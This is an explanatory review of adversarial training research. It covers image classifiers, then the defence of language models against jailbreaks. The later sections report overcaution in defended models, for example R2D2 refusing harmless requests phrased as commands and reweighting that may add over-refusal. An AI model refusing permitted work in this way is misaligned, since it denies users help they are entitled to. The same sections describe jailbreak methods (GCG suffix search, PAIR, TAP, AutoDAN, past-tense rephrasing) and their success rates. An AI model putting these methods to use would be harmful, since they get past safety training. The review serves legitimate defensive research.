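The curvature of the loss rose early in training with both PGD and FGSM. It then levelled off with PGD but kept growing with FGSM until it was 100 times as high. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer that the network needs a more curved loss to combine easy and difficult features. The curvature then happens to break FGSM, and without a working attack, training returns to the easy features. When they removed the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns, the network no longer needed to combine the two,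 curvature stayed low and training did not collapse.

On this account, the first step towards a weaker attack needn't lower the loss. The loss falls once FGSM has begun to fail, because the network is then in effect training on clean images. This fits the rise in clean accuracy from 73% to 80% in Pan's own run and the doubling of FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw.

A flat training loss is hard to reconcile with such changes, but the way Pan measured it may explain it. The lines start from the averaged weights, not the current weights just before the collapse. Averaging usually improves a network (it raised PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% in the benchmark), so the collapsed weights may have the same loss as the averaged weights but a lower loss than the weights they developed from.

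A loss that changes by up to 7.5% is less flat than it sounds, because Pan also trained with strong label smoothing. Under the usual definition, this lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to 64% and gives each of the other nine classes 4%. Even a perfect network then has a loss of 1.44, and guessing gives 2.30. If the loss were 1.9, a 7.5% change would be 0.14, almost a third of what training could still remove.

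The failed reset is further evidence against pure drift in plain FGSM training. A network that keeps moving in one direction must be pushed that way consistently, and the gradient of the training loss is the obvious source. Zhao and colleagues found something similar. Fine-tuning collapsed networks on clean images for an epoch restored stable training, but they report that the collapse tends to come back.

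Random drift is more plausible for Pan's own method, where only some runs collapsed and a reset could permanently rescue a run. But Pan measured the flat loss in plain FGSM training, where the drift has a direction, rather than in that method, where the drift is supposedly random. A more direct test would track the FGSM loss of the current weights, without label smoothing, from batch to batch through the collapse.

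## Robust overfitting after the learning rate falls

Catastrophic overfitting happens when the training attack stops working, but PGD training can also lose robustness while its attack works as intended. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that robustness on test images peaked partway through PGD training and then declined, while robustness on training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. Ordinary deep networks rarely behave this way. They can learn every training example and still improve on new ones, so developers usually train them for as long as possible.

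### A peak soon after epoch 100

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Rice and colleagues trained a wide network for 200 epochs on ten-step PGD attacks with ε = 8. The learning rate started at 0.1, and they divided it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the robust error on test images (the share that the network misclassifies under attack) fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Over the same period, the error on clean test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so tracking clean error would not have revealed the overfitting.

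The same thing happened on all four datasets they tried, with both a per-pixel limit and an ℓ2 limit on the perturbation:

| Dataset | Per-pixel limit: lowest error | Per-pixel limit: final error | ℓ2 limit: lowest error | ℓ2 limit: final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
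| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The per-pixel budget was 8, or 4 for ImageNet. The ImageNet results look the most dramatic, but they come from continuing to train public networks that were already robust, and the error varied a lot across the last few epochs.

A stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting but not this decline, because the network does resist attacks on those images. The strength of the training attack doesn't seem to cause the decline. When Rice and colleagues trained with a single-step attack whose step was short enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, robust error on CIFAR-10 still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

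### Learning-rate schedules and early stopping

Because the decline followed the drop in the learning rate so closely, Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10. One lowered the rate in many small steps, two lowered it gradually, and one raised it before lowering it again. Robust overfitting appeared with all four, and none reached as low an error as the schedule with the sudden drop.

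Lowering the learning rate initially helps. In a smaller network, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 gave a lowest error of 46.7%, while lowering it only to 0.05 gave 49.3%. Overfitting can also begin without a drop in the rate. On SVHN, robustness began to decline before the first drop, probably because training had started at a rate of 0.01.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out images. Choosing it on the test images would make the result look too good, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images instead. The checkpoint they chose had a test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% of the best checkpoint overall.

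Early stopping also changed the ranking of published methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images, had seemed clearly better than PGD training, with a reported robust error of 43.4%. But the best checkpoint from plain PGD training had an error of 42.3% under the same attack and with the same kind of network. The published TRADES result had also come from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error, measured with a slightly stronger attack, rose from 45.0% to 50.6%. Part of the apparent progress since PGD training had therefore come from stopping at the right time.

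They also tested the usual remedies for overfitting on the smaller network:

| Remedy | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Cutout, which blanks out part of each image | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images labelled by a classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

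Stronger weight penalties closed the gap between training and test error, but only by raising both. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Doubling the width of the main CIFAR-10 network lowered its best error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

Only the extra images clearly worked better than early stopping. With them, robustness no longer declined steadily, but the error fluctuated by almost 10 percentage points between epochs, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered.

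### A game thrown out of balance

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game of alternating moves and argue that the lower learning rate upsets the balance between attacker and defender. Their explanation builds on non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict a label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

Suppose the attacker perturbs a training photograph of a dog so that the network calls it a cat. According to Wang and colleagues, the perturbation works by adding a faint pattern that the network associates with cats. They tested this with a version of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, using attacked images that had fooled the adversarially trained network and labelling them with its wrong predictions. A network given ordinary training on these images reached over 55% accuracy on clean, correctly labelled test images. With random labels instead,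 accuracy was about 10%, the level expected from guessing.

At a high learning rate, each update is too coarse for the network to learn an exception for every such image. The attacker keeps succeeding about as often as before, and robustness stays level. After the rate drops, the network can draw a more complicated boundary around individual training images. It learns that a particular photograph with a faint cat pattern shows a dog. This lowers the training loss, but the network now also associates the faint cat pattern with dogs.

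This false association makes it easier for an attacker to find an effective perturbation at test time. Previously, the attacker had to add a pattern from another class to make the network misclassify a new photograph of a cat. Now the attacker can strengthen the faint cat pattern already in the photograph, and the network may classify the image as a dog.

The linear classifier that never converged had a related problem, since it also learned to associate non-robust features with the wrong classes. Its weights kept reversing from round to round, whereas here the false associations remain because they work on the training images.

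### Old attacks on later checkpoints

If the drop in the learning rate upsets the balance between attacker and defender, training without a drop shouldn't lead to robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues kept the rate at 0.1 for up to 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and saw no robust overfitting. When they lowered it at different epochs, overfitting began soon after each drop. They also divided the rate by different factors, up to 20, at epoch 100, and found that overfitting was worse with larger factors.

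To test whether the network had memorized its training attacks, they saved attacked training images that had fooled it at epoch 60 and showed them to later checkpoints. They made these attacks with ε = 16, twice the limit used in training, so that the images would contain stronger non-robust features. Checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly if the learning rate had not been lowered, and most of them correctly if it had. This improvement didn't carry over to attacks on test images.

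Any account of overfitting would predict this kind of memorization, but the idea of false associations makes a more specific prediction. If training attacks often made the network classify dogs as cats before the learning rate dropped, test attacks should more often make it classify cats as dogs afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. It grew after the drop and stayed close to zero in training runs without a drop. Errors on test images also became more symmetric, with the network mistaking cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats.

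They also attacked test images using later checkpoints and measured how often the epoch-60 network gave the same wrong answers. It did so less often as the checkpoints got later, which they took to mean that successful attacks no longer needed patterns from the wrong class. But attacks may also transfer less well simply because later checkpoints differ more from the epoch-60 network.

They then added faint patterns to the training images, using perturbations of up to 4 that lowered the loss instead of raising it. After ten more epochs of adversarial training, stronger patterns led to worse robustness on test images. The damage was much smaller if the learning rate hadn't dropped. This is good evidence that non-robust features in the training data do more harm at a low learning rate.

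### Rebalanced training

Wang and colleagues' remedy, ReBAT (rebalanced adversarial training), limits how closely the defender can fit its training attacks. It lowers the learning rate much less than usual, dividing it by 1.5 instead of 10 on CIFAR-10. It also keeps a running average of the weights, θ̄, and adds a penalty when the current network's output differs from that of the averaged network:

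L = CE(f_θ(x′), y) + λ · KL(f_θ(x′) ‖ f_θ̄(x′))

Here x′ is the attacked image, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and f is the network's output, a probability for each class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ is the penalty's weight. A second version, ReBAT++, also strengthens the attacker by raising ε from 8 to 10 after the learning rate drops.

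These are results for a small network on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at ε = 8:

| Training | Final clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.7% | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 84.9% | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| Averaging and the penalty, usual drop | 82.4% | 50.6% | 49.0% |
| Averaging and a small drop, no penalty | 82.4% | 50.8% | 50.6% |
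| ReBAT | 81.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| ReBAT++ | 78.9% | 51.5% | 51.4% |

ReBAT almost eliminated the decline and took about 3% longer per epoch than PGD training. Most of the benefit came from combining weight averaging with a smaller drop in the learning rate, and the penalty added little beyond that. The network also fitted its training attacks less closely, with robust accuracy on training images of 65% at epoch 200, compared with over 80% for PGD training.

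Weight averaging probably explains why these results seem to conflict with the finding that a small drop in the learning rate gave a worse best checkpoint. A large drop makes the updates smaller, so the weights fluctuate less, which may explain the brief improvement that Rice and colleagues saw. Averaging also smooths out fluctuations, but it doesn't help the network memorize individual attacks.

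ReBAT could also benefit from longer training. When Wang and colleagues combined it with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, robust accuracy rose from 50.2% after 200 epochs to 51.3% after 500. With CutMix and weight averaging but no ReBAT, it rose only from 49.6% to 49.7%.

### Small losses, wrong labels and sharp minima

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attributed robust overfitting to training images on which the network still has a low loss after the attack. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left these images out, but continued when they instead removed images with large losses before overfitting began. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had become small only after the learning rate dropped.

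This finding mostly supports the balance account, because a sudden fall in an attacked image's loss after the learning rate drops is what we would expect if the model had memorized the attack. Yu and colleagues identify the examples that cause the harm, and Wang and colleagues offer a reason why learning them is harmful.

Yu and colleagues tested their explanation further by preventing the network from fitting the low-loss images too easily. One method scales up any loss below 1.5 to 1.5, so an image with a loss of 0.3 gets five times its normal influence on the weights. On CIFAR-10, this method kept robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at 56.9% until the end of training, but AutoAttack reduced even the best checkpoint to 28.1%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary PGD training. A network therefore isn't necessarily robust just because its test accuracy never declines during training.

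Their other method perturbs the weights in a direction that raises the loss on these images, then trains the network at the perturbed weights. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 50.7% and ended at 50.3%. This small drop is much better evidence that fitting low-loss images too closely causes the decline.

Some researchers blame wrong labels instead. An attack can change what an image appears to show while its label stays the same, as Bartoldson and colleagues saw in some CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8. Memorizing such labels could make the network worse on new images. Wang and colleagues object that explanations based on memorizing labels don't account for the near absence of overfitting in ordinary training. That objection is weak if the attacks create the label errors, since ordinary training has no attacks. An experiment by Yu and colleagues is stronger evidence against the explanation. Wrongly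 labelled images should often have large losses, but removing the images with large losses didn't stop the overfitting. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because a large loss is only a rough sign of a wrong label.

Another explanation is that robust overfitting comes from the sharp minimum the network moves into, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. Adversarial weight perturbation makes the minimum flatter by training the network at slightly perturbed weights. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, networks trained this way peaked at 50.1% robust accuracy and ended at 49.9%. Flatness helps, but sharpness may be a consequence of memorizing attacks rather than a separate cause. ReBAT's penalty also flattens the loss, by restricting how the network fits its training images.

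### The loss of cross-class features

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose that the network gives up useful features instead of learning harmful ones. A cross-class feature is one that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help the network rule out a bird, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

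To measure this, Wei and colleagues looked at the last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a class score. For each class i, they recorded the contribution of every feature to the correct score and averaged these contributions over attacked test images. This gives a vector Aᵢ. They then added up the positive cosines between the vectors of different classes:

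CAS = Σ max(0, cos(Aᵢ, Aⱼ)), over all i ≠ j

CAS stands for class attribution similarity. Suppose wheels contribute 2 to both the car and truck scores, and each class has one feature of its own that contributes 1. The two classes' vectors are then (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.8. If the wheels' contribution falls to 0.5, the cosine falls to 0.2.

On CIFAR-10, CAS rose until the network was most robust and then fell well below its early level. Wei and colleagues saw a similar fall on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget, and in a network of a different type, a vision transformer. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with larger perturbation budgets:

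| Training ε | Measure | Epoch 10 | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | CAS | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 8 | Robust accuracy | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12 | CAS | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 12 | Robust accuracy | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16 | CAS | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| 16 | Robust accuracy | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

CAS can't fully explain robust overfitting. In all three cases, the last checkpoint had a much lower CAS than the network at epoch 10 but was more robust. CAS also fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, which has a different cause, so CAS may decline whenever a network becomes less robust, whatever the reason.

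Results with softer labels offer some support for the idea. In knowledge distillation, the network learns partly from the probabilities that another network gives to all the classes, so a car image may also count as slightly truck-like. This reduces the penalty for using wheels. Wei and colleagues found that distillation largely preserved CAS and prevented most of the overfitting. But softer labels would also help if the original labels were wrong, so this result doesn't show which account is right.

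Their mathematical model has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it, and is zero elsewhere. The loss is the highest wrong class score minus the correct one, plus a penalty on large weights. The network gives weight w₁ to every exclusive feature and w₂ to every shared one. Under attack, the average lead of the correct class over its closest rival is

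w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

The 2ε appears because the attacker can both lower a feature that supports the correct class and raise one that supports the rival. The additional loss of σ/√π comes from the correct class sharing a different feature with each of its two rivals. A shared feature helps only against the rival that lacks it, so the closer rival is the one that lacks the weaker feature.

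With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the w₂ that minimizes the loss is zero once ε exceeds about 0.36, while the corresponding w₁ stays positive until ε reaches 0.5. But Wei and colleagues prove that for any ε below 0.5, raising w₂ from zero to w₁ makes the correct class more likely to score higher than any given other class under attack. In this model, minimizing the loss can therefore make the network discard features that would have made it more robust.

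### Stronger attackers

The accounts differ most clearly over what should happen when the attacker becomes stronger. Yu and colleagues tested attack budgets up to ε = 10 and found no robust overfitting at small budgets but a lot at large ones. Wang and colleagues tested budgets up to ε = 20 and found that overfitting was worst near ε = 10 and milder at larger budgets.

On the balance account, weak attacks contain few non-robust features, so memorizing them does little harm, and very strong attacks are too hard to memorize even at a low learning rate. The small-loss account can also explain the peak, because few images would reach a small loss under very strong attacks. The wrong-label account explains it less well, since larger perturbations should produce more wrong labels. It would need the further assumption that the network eventually can't memorize them all.

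Wei and colleagues explain the decline above ε = 8 differently. They argue that strong attacks make cross-class features hard to learn from the start, so the network has fewer of them to lose. In their measurements, CAS peaks lower and falls less at ε = 12 and ε = 16, which fits this explanation.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They trained with ε = 8 until the learning rate dropped and only then raised the budget. They used weight averaging in every run and tested every network with AutoAttack at ε = 8:

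| ε after the drop | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.9% | 43.8% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 50.9% | 46.1% | 82.5% |
| 12 | 51.0% | 47.7% | 80.3% |
| 14 | 50.3% | 48.5% | 76.7% |
| 16 | 49.6% | 48.5% | 73.1% |

Before the learning rate dropped, these networks all had the same opportunity to learn cross-class features. The stronger attacks came later and, based on Wei and colleagues' mathematical model, should have made the network discard more of these features. Instead, overfitting became milder, mainly because the final networks were more robust. This favors the balance account. The result could still be consistent with the broader idea of cross-class features, because stronger attacks also keep the training loss high, and Wei and colleagues expect the network to discard these features only once that loss is low.

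### Training on generated images

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, added images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to the CIFAR-10 training set. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, however many they had generated, so the extra data didn't make an epoch longer. With 400 epochs of training, ε = 8 and AutoAttack as the test, they got these results:

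| Generated images available | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.3% | 64.2% |

With at least 500,000 generated images, early stopping no longer made much difference, and training for more epochs now helped. In a separate series with 20 million generated images and larger batches, robust accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. The best checkpoint of the longest run came at epoch 2,358.

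Robust accuracy depended on the quality of the generated images. When Wang, Pang and colleagues generated a million images with only five diffusion steps, the images were far from the real data by a standard measure of image quality, and robust accuracy was 57.8%. With 20 steps, it was 63.4%.

The learning rate fell during all of these runs, so a lower rate isn't enough to cause robust overfitting. That contradicts the simplest version of the balance account, in which the drop alone upsets the balance between attacker and defender. A broader version still fits, because memorizing attacks can do harm only if the defender is able to memorize them. In the runs with a million generated images, the network trained on each generated image only about 14 times in 400 epochs, compared with 400 times for each original image when there was no generated data. Robust accuracy on the training images also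 fell as the amount of data grew, which is consistent with less memorization.

The original images made up a fifth of the training data in the 2,400-epoch run, so each came up about 480 times, yet there was no visible overfitting. Perhaps the network didn't memorize the attacks on these images, or perhaps it did and the generated images corrected the false associations. Replaying old attacks on the original images would help to show which.

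The model of Wei and colleagues does not explain why robust overfitting disappeared when the dataset became large enough. In that model, the network minimizes its average loss over all possible data, so it would discard shared features even with unlimited training images.

More data could help even without a game between attacker and defender, since larger datasets also reduce ordinary overfitting. The stronger evidence for the balance account is the peak near ε = 10 and the finding that errors in training led to the reverse errors in testing. If false associations cause the decline, those reverse errors shouldn't increase in networks trained on millions of generated images, even after the learning rate falls.

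## Language models trained on searched prompts and embedding attacks

Tokens can't be shifted by small amounts as pixels can, so researchers have adapted adversarial training for language models in two ways. Some search through real tokens, despite the computation required. Others perturb the embeddings, the numbers the model converts each token into.

### The cost of searching over tokens

One common text attack adds a suffix of perhaps 20 tokens to an unchanged harmful request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ such suffixes. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements might make a harmful answer more likely, then runs the model on several hundred of them and keeps the best. It has to test them because replacing a token is a large change, and the gradient is only reliable for tiny ones.

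GCG usually repeats this for 500 steps. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor (GPU). An earlier group had avoided this computation by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, but got poor results.

### R2D2's pool of attacks

Mazeika and colleagues proposed R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them bit by bit as the defender changes. Each prompt comes with a target, which is the harmful reply that the attacker wants. One training update has three steps:

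1. The trainer draws eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. GCG improves each of them for five steps against the current defender.
3. The trainer updates the defender on the improved prompts and on ordinary conversations.

Every 50 updates, the trainer also resets 20% of the pool, so that the attacks stay varied.

This attack is recomputed starting from earlier results, much like the single-step image method FGSM-PGI. A prompt that stays in the pool for 250 updates comes up about 11 times and gets about 55 search steps, far fewer than in a full GCG run. The training run of 500 updates took 128 GPU-hours, while running GCG from scratch for all 4,000 prompts drawn would have taken more than 1,300.

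The loss has three terms:

L = −log(1 − f(t | x)) − log f(r | x) + L_conv

Here f(t | x) is the probability that the defender answers prompt x with the target t, and r is a fixed refusal. The first term, the "away loss", trains the defender to make the target less likely. If an attack gives the target a probability of 0.9, this term is 2.30, and at 0.1 it is 0.11. The second term, the "toward loss", trains the defender to make the refusal more likely. L_conv is the usual training loss on harmless conversations, and it keeps the defender from learning to refuse everything.

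### Attacks that R2D2 had and hadn't seen

Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B and used the same conversation data as Zephyr 7B, an open model that therefore serves as the comparison. They tested both on 400 harmful text requests. These are the shares of test cases in which the attack succeeded:

| Attack | How it works | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% |
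| GCG, transferred | Reuses suffixes found on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Human jailbreaks | Uses prompts written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | A language model explores many rewrites | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 resisted GCG far better than the other models they tested, but it gave little protection against PAIR and TAP. They concluded that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

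The black-box attacks PAIR and TAP can rewrite the whole request, whereas the white-box attack GCG only adds a suffix, so they search a different set of prompts. This is a simpler explanation for why they beat GCG on R2D2 than gradient masking, although Athalye and colleagues listed black-box attacks beating white-box ones as a warning sign of masking. Suffixes found on other models also worked less well on R2D2 than those found on R2D2 itself, as one would expect without masking.

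R2D2's protection was uneven even without an attack. Zephyr complied with 83% of short, self-contained harmful requests and R2D2 with 1%. When the request referred to an accompanying text, Zephyr complied 86% of the time and R2D2 48%.

R2D2 seemed to remain useful, scoring 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. But *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that it often refused harmless requests phrased as commands, as most of the training prompts were. It refused to tell a story when ordered to, but agreed when asked politely. It also complied with a harmful request when asked politely, because it had partly learned to recognize attacks by their grammar. Many standard benchmarks miss this because they leave out the chat template (the markers that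 normally surround a user's message), and R2D2 refuses much less without it.

### Moving the attack into embedding space

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and these numbers can change by small amounts. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore attack the embeddings, which brings back the gradient steps and the perturbation budget of image attacks:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ))

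Here x stands for the embeddings of a harmful request and ŷ for a harmful answer. The attacker takes ten steps, and the perturbation of each token may be no longer than ε, which they set at 5–10% of the average length of an embedding. (Latent adversarial training perturbs deeper activations instead.)

Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimizes

E[ −log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) ] − E[ log f(y′ | x′) ]

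where y is a refusal and (x′, y′) is a harmless request with its answer. As in R2D2, the terms push the defender toward the refusal, away from the harmful answer and toward normal behavior. The game isn't quite zero-sum, because the attacker only tries to make ŷ more likely and ignores the refusal.

The second method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It measures how far the attacked defender has moved toward the refusal, compared with the original model θ₀ without an attack:

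h = log[ f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ] − log[ f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

Training minimizes (h − 1/(2β))², so the target is a fixed shift from the original model. With β = 0.25, the target is h = 2, where the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer are about seven times as high as in the original model. Raising h further increases the loss, which limits the pressure to refuse everything.

An embedding attack needs 20 passes through the model, while R2D2's five search steps need 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAPO reduces total computation by a factor of 299 compared with an R2D2 run of 2,000 updates. Mazeika and colleagues reported 500 updates, which would reduce the factor to about 75.

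### How far the protection carries over to text

Perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any tokens, so no user could type these attacks, but training on them still helped against real text. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr trained with CAT, compared with 40% against R2D2 in the same test. The smaller Phi-3-Mini withstood every GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attack after training with CAPO, but PAIR still often succeeded against the CAT versions of Phi-3-Mini and Mistral. The CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2, although the grammar of a request also affected their responses.

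The perturbations were essential, since the same fine-tuning without them made Gemma, another small model, no more robust. A single attack step of size ε gave about as much robustness as ten steps, but slightly lower usefulness. The model showed no sign of the collapse that single-step training can cause in image networks, but CAPO training lasted only 360 updates. Larger values of ε made the model more robust but less useful, and extreme values made it useless.

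Training on embedding attacks has been less successful against prompt injection. *SecPO* (2026) added them to preference training for Llama-3.1-8B in six configurations, and none improved on training with fixed text attacks. In one, going from five to ten attack steps lowered the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, still above the rate for fixed text, but also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.0% to 69.7%. The paper's main method did better. Researchers searched for new text attacks on successive checkpoints and rarely found an effective one after training step 30.

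### A theory of embedding attacks

To explain why perturbed embeddings protect against text at all, Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a much simpler system. Their linear transformer sees N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. In training, the attacker shifts the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. Apart from constants, the error under attack is at most

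(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Training with a larger ε lowers this limit on the error from input attacks.

This makes the transfer plausible but doesn't prove it for real language models, because an upper bound on the error can fall while the error itself stays the same. The singular values also depend on training, so they may change when ε changes.

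The formula also favors singular values of similar size. With ε = 1, two singular values of 2 give a fraction of 32/17, or about 1.9, while 3 and 1 give 82/2 = 41. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT, the sum of squared differences between the singular values and their mean. It is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. They called the result ER-CAT and tested it on six models. The win rate below is the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older reference model, adjusted for length:

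| Model | GCG success: CAT | GCG success: ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
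| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off. That is fair for Llama-2 and Qwen, but Llama-3.1 lost a third of its remaining win rate for a small gain against GCG. The gains for Vicuna and Mistral may not come from the penalty, because the adversarial loss had a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and a lower weight alone should preserve more usefulness. Changing the size of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect. Running CAT with the lower weight and no penalty would show whether the penalty contributed to the gains.

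The table's more important result may be that CAT can make models much less useful. Every model lost some usefulness, and Mistral lost most of its own, although scores on multiple-choice tests in other studies barely changed.

### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over all attacked prompts, so a few on which the defender still fails badly may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, proposed WARDEN, which weights each prompt by its loss:

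wᵢ ∝ exp(Lᵢ / τ)

A smaller τ (tau) gives the hardest prompts more weight. If a batch contains two prompts with losses of 1 and 3, they get 45% and 55% of the weight at τ = 10, and 27% and 73% at τ = 2. The formula comes from letting a second adversary choose the worst possible weights for the data, within a limit on how far they may depart from equal. One version of WARDEN learns τ along with the model, and the other solves for the best τ in every batch.

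WARDEN changes only this averaging, so it can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT, a method that trains on both text and embedding attacks. Zhang and colleagues averaged the success rates of direct requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, and counted how many of 40 harmless requests each model answered:

| Model and base method | Choice of τ | Attack success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
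|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Solved | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Solved | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Solved | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Learned | 6.3% → 0.0% | 100% → 65.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | Learned | 1.3% → 0.0% | 97.5% → 100% |

Mistral with CAPO is the clearest success. For Zephyr with CAPO and one version of Llama-3, much of the added safety may be over-refusal. The two attack success rates of zero are also uncertain because the tests used only 40 harmful requests, and an attack that fails on all 40 could still have a true success rate of about 7%.

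Robustness was best with a moderate limit on reweighting and declined when more was allowed, presumably because a few extreme prompts then dominated training. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that reweighting the attacks in the training set can't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

### Ordinary requests outside the training set

Some of the attacks missing from training are very simple. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as questions about the past. With 20 attempts per request, the success rate against R2D2 rose from 23% to 98%, or from 21% to 56% according to a second, stricter judge model. These questions contain no optimized suffix, so training against GCG had not taught R2D2 to refuse them.

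Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped the past-tense attack by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals. When these examples made up 2% of the data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack no longer worked, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. To block other rephrasings this way, developers would have to think of each one in advance.

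Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarial training has concentrated on the wrong part of the problem. CAT addresses failures that occur because the attacker missed the worst perturbation of a training prompt. A defender can also fail because the training prompts cover too little of ordinary language, which is the weakness that past-tense and translated requests exploit.

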